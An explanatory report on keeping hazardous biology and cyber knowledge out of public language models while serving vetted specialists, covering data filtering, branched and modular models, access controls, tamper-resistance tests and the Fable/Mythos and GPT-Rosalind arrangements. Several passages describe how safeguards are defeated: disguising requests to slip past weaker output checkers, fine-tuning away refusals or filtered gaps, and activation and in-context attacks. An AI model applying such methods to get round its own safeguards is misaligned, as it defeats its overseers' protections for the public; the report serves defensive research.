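# Building an unfiltered specialist model alongside a hazard-filtered public model

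## The dual-use problem and the three ways to build a specialist model

Dual-use knowledge can be used both to protect people and to cause serious harm. It includes parts of virology and much of what is known about breaking into software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of it from their training text, and their developers have to decide who gets to use it. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer would be useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants a virus to get past existing immunity.

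A chatbot can't tell the researcher from the attacker because it has only the text they type, not who they are or why they ask. If the developer trains the model to refuse, the researcher gets no help, but if the model answers, the attacker can break a plainly harmful project into ordinary-looking questions and collect the answers.

Filtering the training data is a more drastic remedy. The developer removes hazardous material before training, so that even a user who jailbreaks the model can get little of it. But this also denies the material to legitimate researchers. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that removing dual-use knowledge from a model can badly hurt its beneficial uses, and the loss tends to spread to related subjects. When Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained hazardous biology and hacking knowledge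 out of a finished model, its scores on introductory virology and computer security also dropped sharply. A better filter may remove less of the related knowledge, but people who work on dangerous pathogens or software flaws need the hazardous material itself. A specialist model is a model, or a configuration of one, that has this knowledge and is available only to vetted users.

### How a model comes to know things

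A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that store everything the model has learned. In pretraining, the long first stage, the weights start out random, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes, and the network works through a huge body of text, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

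The next stage, midtraining, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually a shorter one on more specialised text, such as code and mathematics, mixed with general text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of instructional and subject-specific material.

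Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. The datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning is the general term for training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone with the weights can do it, not only the model's developer.

Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training draws them out in a form people can use. Teaching a model to refuse therefore leaves the knowledge in the model, which is why researchers are interested in filtering pretraining data. In the pipeline Anthropic has described, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer discards those above a threshold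 and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues first run a keyword search that takes little compute, so most documents never reach the classifier. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They hide the hazardous tokens, or stop the model from learning to predict them, and keep the rest of the document.

A filtered model can still learn part of what the filter was meant to remove. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model that never received a training signal on positions where the king is in check. In those positions, it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, however, the one it ranked highest was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.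 Training on other positions had taught it most of how to choose a reply, but not that it had to answer the check. A model trained on all of biology except the dangerous parts presumably has similar partial knowledge of what was left out.

### Three ways to supply what the filter removed

The developer still has the documents that the filter removed. It needs a way to train a model for vetted users on them while keeping them out of the public model.

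The most direct approach is to pretrain two models, one for the public on the filtered corpus, which excludes virology, and one for specialists on the whole corpus. The specialist model learns virology alongside everything else from the start of pretraining, as any ordinary unfiltered model does. The developer has to run the most expensive stage of development twice, and then post-train, test and host a second model.

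Branching lets the two models share pretraining, the stage that takes the most compute. The developer pretrains a single filtered base model and copies it. One copy goes through post-training and becomes the public model. The other first goes through continued pretraining on the material the filter removed, which means further training on raw text with the same next-token objective. Developers usually mix in some of the earlier general data, a practice called replay, because a network trained on one subject alone tends to get worse at others. Instead of updating all of the copy's weights, the developer can freeze them and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank weights. The main uncertainty with branching is whether a subject learned late and in one block ends up as well integrated as one learned throughout pretraining.

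With removable modules, a single network stores each restricted subject in its own group of parameters, which the developer switches on for users with clearance and off for everyone else. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call the set of capabilities available in a given configuration its capability profile. A network with several modules can offer many profiles. This restricts access fully only if the knowledge stays inside its module. If some virology knowledge has leaked into the shared weights, the model will still have it when the virology module is off.

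A lighter approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information provided in context, and they suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to restricted databases for trusted users. This may be enough for looking things up, but it seems less likely to be enough for work in which an expert's background knowledge shapes which question to ask.

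The alternative to all of these is current commercial practice, in which a company serves one model with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. This requires no extra training, but the public's copy contains everything the specialist's does, and someone may find a way around its safeguards.

### Wybitul's access controls

Whichever model is restricted, someone has to control access to it. Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users a model with the hazards removed and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the full base model. They noted that the provider would then need to verify who its customers are and what they want. Wybitul later developed the idea in more detail.

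In his framework, the provider sorts sensitive topics into categories with help from subject experts and attaches a check to each. In his pathogen-biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. The system classifies each model output and looks up the user's credentials. It then answers, answers with closer logging, or refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. It refuses grey-zone requests by default.

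The inconvenience would affect few people. Wybitul estimated from a dataset of one million Claude conversations that 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens. The true share is probably lower, because his keywords were broad enough to catch neuroscience and general genetics. He concedes three harder problems: the system ties real names to sensitive questions, researchers in some countries may have no certification to show, and some dangerous knowledge may consist of parts that harmless work needs.

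The framework needs a way to recognise which category an output belongs to, and one of Wybitul's candidates is to train separate models and route each user to the right one. He grants that this is very robust, since the model an unauthorised user reaches does not contain the forbidden knowledge. But he judges it impractical because a provider would have to train and maintain "potentially dozens" of variants. Five restricted subjects, each either included or left out, would make 32 combinations. The objection is much weaker for a developer who is content with two models, a public one and a single specialist that knows everything. This developer avoids most of the expense but gives up some precision, since a virologist who uses the specialist also gets the hacking knowledge.

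Wybitul prefers a single model with expert modules. To build it, a developer would first use unlearning to remove the restricted subjects from a base model, then train a new network to imitate the cleaned model. During this second training, gradient routing (letting chosen data update only chosen parameters) would steer each restricted subject into its own module. If a user's question involves virology, the virology module activates as the model begins to answer. A mechanism outside the model detects this, checks the company's database for the user's authorisation, and stops the answer if it finds none.

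The scheme is attractive because an attacker who words a request to avoid activating the module also keeps the module's knowledge out of the answer. Ordinary safeguards, by contrast, often rely on a second, weaker program to check the model's output, and an attacker can sometimes disguise a request so that the model can interpret it but the weaker program can't. The scheme's advantage holds only if the shared part of the network lacks the module's knowledge, and Wybitul presents it as theory, without an experiment. Roland and colleagues have since built related modules, but in their version the operator decides in advance which ones are on.

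### Cost, parity and tamper-resistance

Total cost includes serving as well as training. A model takes up expensive hardware for as long as it is available, and a specialist model that a few thousand people use occasionally will leave much of that hardware idle. Roland and colleagues raise this objection to branching, which saves on pretraining but still leaves the developer with several models to deploy, some with little traffic.

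A specialist model should have capability parity in two senses. It should match the public model on general tasks, because a virologist also writes code, runs statistics and drafts grant applications. It should also match an unfiltered model on the restricted subject, because otherwise vetted users get inferior help with that subject. A specialist made by branching could fall short in either sense, by forgetting general skills during the extra training or by not learning enough about the restricted subject.

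To say how far apart two models are on a subject, researchers often start from loss, the size of a model's error when it predicts text on that subject. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, since late in training even a tiny improvement takes a great deal of computing. Loss-matched compute converts the difference into training effort. Suppose an unfiltered baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.0 on virology papers, having passed 2.2 at step 40,000. A filtered model of the same size finishes its own training at 2.2. On virology, then, it stands where the baseline stood after 40% of its training, and its compute ratio is 0.4. In the notation of Roland and colleagues, slightly simplified,

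compute ratio = s(loss of the filtered model) / s(final loss of the baseline),

where s(x) is the training step at which the baseline's fitted learning curve reaches loss x. They want a ratio of at least 1 on every subject a profile includes and 0 on every subject it excludes. Zero is out of reach in practice, because a model that has learned English and general biology will predict a fair part of any virology paper. Nor does 0.4 mean that the model knows 40% of virology. Learning curves are steep at first and then flatten, so the baseline had made most of its progress by that point.

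Rathi and Radford report the inverse of this kind of ratio, as a slowdown. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, showed a slowdown of about 30 times when the filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000 times when it removed individual tokens. These correspond to ratios of roughly 0.03 and 0.00014. However, they derive the baseline from a series of models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues use successive points in one training run, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

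A public model's tamper-resistance is the amount of further training on a subject needed to give it knowledge it lacks. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures this by fine-tuning a filtered model on medical papers and counting the tokens until it predicts unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. At one billion parameters, a model protected only by filtering caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model throughout pretraining to predict medical text badly, catching up took about 2.1 million tokens.

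O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, report that their filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. The models and subjects differ, but much of the three-thousand-fold gap probably comes from how each study tested whether a model had relearned the filtered material. Loss on medical papers can fall quickly as a model learns how such papers are written, but to answer questions correctly it has to learn facts. A figure for tamper-resistance therefore means little unless the test is also reported.

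The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built with a large group of academics and consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. It has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of real weapons knowledge rather than that knowledge itself, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested their models on 122 biology questions withheld as too hazardous to publish, and the scores were close to those on the public set.

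A low score on WMDP is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence that it can use that knowledge, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. That is only four points below their unfiltered model, which they had trained only until it reached 50%. They therefore also used a subset without the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Even without this flaw, a specialist that matched an unfiltered model on WMDP would have shown little more than equal recall, because multiple-choice questions don't test the work a specialist is needed for, such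 as working out why an experiment failed, reading a microscope image or carrying out a long task with software tools.

### Why it matters who holds the weights

A developer with closed weights runs the model on its own servers and offers access through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor requests, block answers, suspend accounts and decide who may fine-tune the model. Filtering the training data is then one defence among several, useful mainly because it limits the hazardous information a user can get from the model after bypassing the others.

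When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it loses those other defences. O'Brien and colleagues say the defining challenge of open-weight safety is that anyone who downloads the model can modify it as they like. They can fine-tune away its refusals in an afternoon, or train it directly on the missing subject. Open-weight models are also capable enough to interest attackers, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced ones only several months behind the best closed models. A filtered public model with open weights therefore depends mostly on tamper-resistance for protection.

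When Marosi and Antal trained their chess models on the missing data about check, the models reached the target level with between 0.1% and 0.8% of the data a model trained from scratch would have needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps spent restarting training. Models that were better at chess in general needed less. This helps a developer who wants to branch a specialist from a filtered base with little extra training. If the base is public, it also helps an attacker who fine-tunes it on virology, because the process is the same.

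The developer and the attacker differ mostly in their access to data. The developer already has the removed documents sorted, while the attacker has to find them. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting computing power. They take the cost of making WMDP, whose contents are fairly harmless, as a hint that a truly dangerous collection would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require real expertise. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

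## Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind: how vetted users are served in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models closed, and both now offer vetted biologists more than they offer the public. Anthropic loosens the safeguards around a single model for them. OpenAI further trains a version of its general model on life-science data, teaches it to refuse less, and restricts who can use it.

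### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model as both Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It supplied Mythos 5 to that group through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas", and the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, confirms that the two have the same weights. Two upgrades have followed, in September and on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model.

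Fable, the public version, has classifiers that look for risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. When they flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. In June that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Now, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The switch is automatic in most Claude applications, but developers using the API have to configure it themselves. A public user whose biology question is flagged may therefore still get an answer from a weaker model that knows a fair amount of biology.

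At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens or software exploits, so a virologist or a security tester probably triggered the safeguards much more often than average. Anthropic has since adjusted the biology safeguards to produce substantially fewer false positives. A developer that had filtered too much biology out of its training data could not fix the problem as quickly.

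Access to Mythos has widened over the same months. When version 5.1 came out in September, R&D World reported that Anthropic had begun giving it to selected US organisations through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the government. By November, organisations with beneficial projects in biomedical research or cybersecurity could apply. The Cyber Verification Program also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a security team is applying for looser safeguards on whichever of these models it prefers.

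Mythos costs the same as Fable. Both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and version 5.2 of each costs $8 and $40. By default, Anthropic retains data from customers of either model for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This reduces their privacy, which matters to a company with unpublished drug targets or a list of unpatched flaws. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

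Mythos and Fable should perform alike on ordinary tasks because they are the same network. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to Mythos 5's where the classifiers didn't trigger, and similar to Opus 4.8's where they did. Anthropic's November results give figures for both models on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on.

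For the restricted subjects, Anthropic gives scores for Mythos but not for Fable. Comparing Mythos with Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, gives a rough idea of what the public is missing:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% |

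The models that answer Fable's flagged requests are older than Opus 5.5 and have their own safeguards, so the public's real disadvantage is probably larger than these gaps.

Trials with experts come closer to what vetted users do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, quotes the results of two exercises with Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered and overestimated how novel an idea was. Mythos seems to save experts a great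 deal of reading and analysis but still leave them to judge which ideas are good.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for the life sciences. In May 2026 the company set up Rosalind Biodefense, which extends access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A new version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, followed on 3 June. In a September update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), OpenAI announced the end of the research preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. In October it added a plan with sponsored access for academic laboratories, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

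According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the June version by further training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, on data "related to beneficial life sciences capability". It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. The new model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's more widely available models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, but this one doesn't. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers before they get access, and on monitoring and investigating what they do afterwards.

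GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore differs from the public model in knowledge, post-training and safeguards. But a hazard filter apparently wouldn't remove the extra knowledge. OpenAI doesn't list the added data, but it says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. On six tests of potentially dangerous biological and chemical capability, GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one, which tested troubleshooting virology experiments. A virologist who gets access can expect fewer refusals than from the public model, but not more expertise in virology.

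The gains are modest and are in other parts of biology. On Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can link changes in a laboratory procedure to the results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that on MedChemBench, a test of drug design, GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%, with GPT-Rosalind using 7.2% fewer tokens. It also reports that GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens on GeneBench, a test of long genomics analyses.

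On its current product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the company combines score and token use into a single measure, performance per token. It claims an increase of 53.7% on GeneBench and 18.0% on MedChemBench, without naming the baseline. The June MedChemBench figures work out at the same 18%, since

(27.5 / 25.1) / (1 − 0.072) ≈ 1.18,

so the page is probably comparing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5. If so, the GeneBench figure implies a score only about 6% higher in relative terms, because 1.537 × 0.69 ≈ 1.06. Most of the apparent improvement in genomics would then come from reaching similar answers with less computation. That is useful to a laboratory with a large bill, but it's a different thing from supplying knowledge the public lacks.

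Some of OpenAI's risk tests are closer to laboratory work than the multiple-choice questions of WMDP. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with relevant PhDs wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications. For each procedure, they wrote three questions describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. A model can't look up the answers, because the procedures aren't online. In another test, models design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins. OpenAI set the threshold at an 80% win rate over a simple, freely available design program, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored significantly below it.

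To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must show OpenAI that it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and good security. OpenAI also verifies the identity of applicants outside government. Approved customers must limit use to authorised staff with a legitimate need and guard against misuse by insiders, and OpenAI can withdraw their access. The permissions cover only biology. GPT-Rosalind keeps the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, so a vetted biologist doesn't also get help breaking into computers. A developer that put all the restricted knowledge into one specialist model would need similar safeguards to limit each profession to its own subject.

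OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-Rosalind-6, and may have trained it differently. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, keeps four of the six earlier biology tests, including the one on virology troubleshooting, and replaces the other two with four new ones. Three of the new tests involve viruses, covering how coronaviruses enter cells, the protein shell of a virus called AAV, and the joint evolution of phages and plasmids. Trust-based access is still one of the safeguards.

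### Filtering and what the models still know

Anthropic lists classifiers, fallback models, verification programmes and monitoring as safeguards on the Fable 5.2 product page. OpenAI lists access controls, trained refusals, monitoring and contractual requirements for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Neither company presents a lack of hazardous knowledge as a safeguard for these models, though both may still remove some hazardous documents before pretraining. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change from earlier cards in the training section of Anthropic's November system card, so a major new filter for version 5.2 seems unlikely.

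Test results are better evidence of how much hazardous knowledge remains. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's current flagship before its release in November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received several variants of the same model checkpoint. One had no system-level classifiers for biology, and another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable across its biology benchmarks. If OpenAI filtered the pretraining data, a great deal of hazardous knowledge still remained in the model.

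SecureBio also found a weakness that OpenAI corrected quickly. With the system-level classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. The whole assessment, from first access to final report, took less than three weeks. All the variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers compensated for a lapse in the model's own training. A developer can repair a safeguard in days, but it has to keep checking, because a new version of a model may refuse less than the last one with the same knowledge.

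### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a public post in 2026 why the company decided against filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering, unlike most other methods, could protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights.

Anthropic, however, had found that removing only the material directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those areas. Wei didn't give figures. The result is plausible because most of the science behind a weapon is ordinary science. It also fits the chess experiment by Marosi and Antal, in which a model worked out much of a missing subject from neighbouring ones.

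Filtering more broadly gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved the results, but that the company would probably have had to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would have made its models much less useful to scientists. He wasn't convinced that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss.

His other objection was that models increasingly do their own research with tools. A model that can search the web and read papers doesn't need to have memorised them. Wei wrote that Anthropic also tried filtering for this and still didn't get enough assurance against misuse, though he didn't explain what it had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' own results support the general point, since their filtered models could use hazardous information that someone gave them.

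Anthropic chose classifiers, which Wei considered a strong defence and much easier to adapt to new threats and attacks. He limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might still be worthwhile for subjects with little legitimate use, or for research papers on how developers control AI systems.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought people should see more evidence before letting it move them for or against filtering. He wanted to know how much dangerous capability and how much neighbouring knowledge each filter had removed, compared with an unfiltered model. He also asked how careful the filtering was. A list of forbidden words throws out many harmless documents, and a multi-stage pipeline can keep more of them.

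O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed documents. In his team's work, replacing removed documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He asked whether Anthropic had tried this, or had tried to restore lost biology by training on safe data afterwards. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these particular experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

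If Anthropic used a crude filter and didn't replace what it removed, a better method might have preserved much more of the science. If it used a careful filter and tested models on long, realistic tasks, its result would be more relevant to current models than O'Brien's experiments, which used models of 7 billion parameters and mostly tested factual knowledge. Wei's wording leaves both possibilities open. An earlier Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, had produced more favourable results for filtering, and Wei didn't say what had changed.

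One participant in the discussion that followed wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the data for Claude Opus 4. According to this participant, Anthropic wanted to keep the model below the capability level at which its own policy requires stronger protection, but the model did not end up clearly below it. If that is right, Anthropic was judging filtering by whether it could make the other safeguards unnecessary, which is a demanding standard. A filter could fall short of that standard and still make misuse harder when combined with classifiers.

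The same distinction limits the argument about tools. A filtered model with a web browser can look up what was filtered out, and a developer needs some form of monitoring to stop it. But monitoring has more to catch when the model must find and understand every step of a dangerous procedure than when it can answer from memory. How much more has to be measured, and it depends on how good the model is at research, which is improving quickly.

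Wei's objection about lost science also depends on everyone using the same model. O'Brien replied that relatively few scientists need dual-use knowledge, so a developer could branch the model to serve them and give everyone else the filtered version. Anthropic already divides its customers this way for access to Mythos. It is still unresolved whether dividing the models as well would be worthwhile.

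### What the arrangement saves and what it leaves exposed

Few designs would cost less than one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic pretrains once and should be able to serve Fable and Mythos from the same pool of hardware, since they have the same weights. This avoids the problem Roland and colleagues raised about specialist models sitting idle. The developer still pays to run classifiers, review applications and investigate suspicious activity, but it would need most of these for a separate specialist too. GPT-Rosalind shares its pretraining with the general model, but it is more expensive because OpenAI has to train and host another set of weights.

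Mythos matches the public model, Fable, on general tasks because the two are the same model, and it keeps whatever Anthropic's training taught it about the restricted subjects. Small differences can still arise when a classifier interrupts Fable during harmless work, which may explain the 0.7-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's capabilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, but it published no separate results for them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's slightly weaker result on virology troubleshooting illustrates that further training on one part of a field does not necessarily improve the rest.

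The public models have no tamper-resistance to measure, because no knowledge was removed from them that an attacker would need to restore. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos without Anthropic's classifiers, which run on the company's servers. Someone who stole an OpenAI model's weights would also get any refusals trained into it, but could remove them with further training. Both companies therefore depend on keeping the weights secret, as well as on the safeguards around them.

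That may be a reasonable trade-off for a closed model, because the developer keeps the model's scientific knowledge and can correct mistakes without another pretraining run. O'Brien argues that companies such as Anthropic can weigh filtering against other safeguards only because they control how people use their models.

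## Deep Ignorance and other experiments that trained filtered and unfiltered models in pairs

A developer that wants to give specialists a different model, and not only different access to the same one, can pretrain twice, once on filtered data for the public and once on all the data for specialists. Several research groups have done this on a small scale to study the effects of filtering. As a control, they trained a second model of the same size and design for as long on unfiltered data. This control also serves as a small example of a specialist model. If the two models perform equally well on ordinary tasks, that is some evidence that they are equally capable outside the restricted subject. The difference in their performance on that subject is roughly what a vetted user would gain from the unfiltered model.

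### How O'Brien's team built its twins

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford presented *Deep Ignorance* at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000, so the team could afford to train several versions. A frontier developer would pay far more to train even one extra version of its model.

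The filter starts with a keyword search. To build the blocklist, the team gave a language model about 15,000 scientific papers on subjects close to WMDP's biology questions and had it pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The list has 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two of them go to a classifier, a small model the team trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. The rest, more than nine in ten, stay in the training data. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the compute of a training run.

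The team tried the filter at two main strengths. The strong filter removes everything the blocklist catches, without using the classifier. This came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The weak filter handles pretraining data the same way and uses the classifier only in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The team replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, mostly harmless science, to keep the amount of science about the same. All the filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

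### What the twins know

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the two stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions and on four common tests of general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
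| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

On the first version of WMDP, where the model can compare the four options, the filtered twins keep a good part of the unfiltered twin's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. The strong filter removed 42% of that advantage. On the second version, where the model can't compare the options, the filtered twins do little better than guessing, and the strong filter removed all of the advantage. Seeing the options together probably lets a model rule some out with ordinary biology, which the filter left in place.

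The team also checked that the filtered models weren't just bad at multiple-choice tests. It trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that touched on the restricted subject. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on the four tests of general ability, compared with 55.5% for the model trained with the strong filter and 57.9% for the one trained with the weak filter. The weak filter's higher average is not good evidence of an improvement, because nearly all of the lead comes from LAMBADA, and elsewhere in the paper the team reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for what seems to be the same unfiltered model, almost five points more than in the table. A difference of two or three points on one of these tests means little. The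 strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU may be real, since MMLU includes biology and the strong filter discards a lot of biology text. Under the weak filter, which adds replacement documents, the drop is 0.1 points.

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* is a poor specialist. It scored 43% on the first version of WMDP, while OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, scored 58% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. Those models had trained on far more text. The filter therefore removed knowledge from a model that would not have had much of it anyway. With longer training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models might widen as the unfiltered one learns more virology, or narrow if the filtered one learns enough general biology to work out some of what it missed.

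### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training, or 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. A company that fine-tuned a public model on its own harmless documents could therefore accidentally disable a safeguard like circuit breaking, but not the protection that filtering provides.

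There were two exceptions. Attacks that alter a model's internal activations, but not its weights, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. These attacks did not work when the model had to score each answer separately, and the team suspects they had mostly taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. More seriously, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together, when the team combined further training with a prompt that contained the relevant text.

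The test stopped at 300 million tokens, and the models' resistance may fail at any point beyond that. This is less than 0.06% of the tokens the models were trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a very large amount, and that an attacker able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They add that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

Deep Ignorance also tried to improve on filtering by teaching models false information, since a model with wrong beliefs might be harder to correct than one with none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the hazardous papers with false information, and the results were mixed into the midtraining data. This had no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised WMDP scores. The papers couldn't have taught the models the correct facts, so the models had presumably become more familiar with the vocabulary and better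 at exploiting flaws in the questions. A rise of a few points on WMDP after any kind of training may have the same explanation.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

To measure how well their filtered models could use hazardous text in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and asked Claude to write a question about each that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and their unfiltered twin did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering even with the abstract, but it would also have stopped them from helping a defender with the same paper.

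A developer that runs a public model on its own servers can screen what the model's search tool finds, but someone who has downloaded the weights can connect the model to any search engine or folder of papers.

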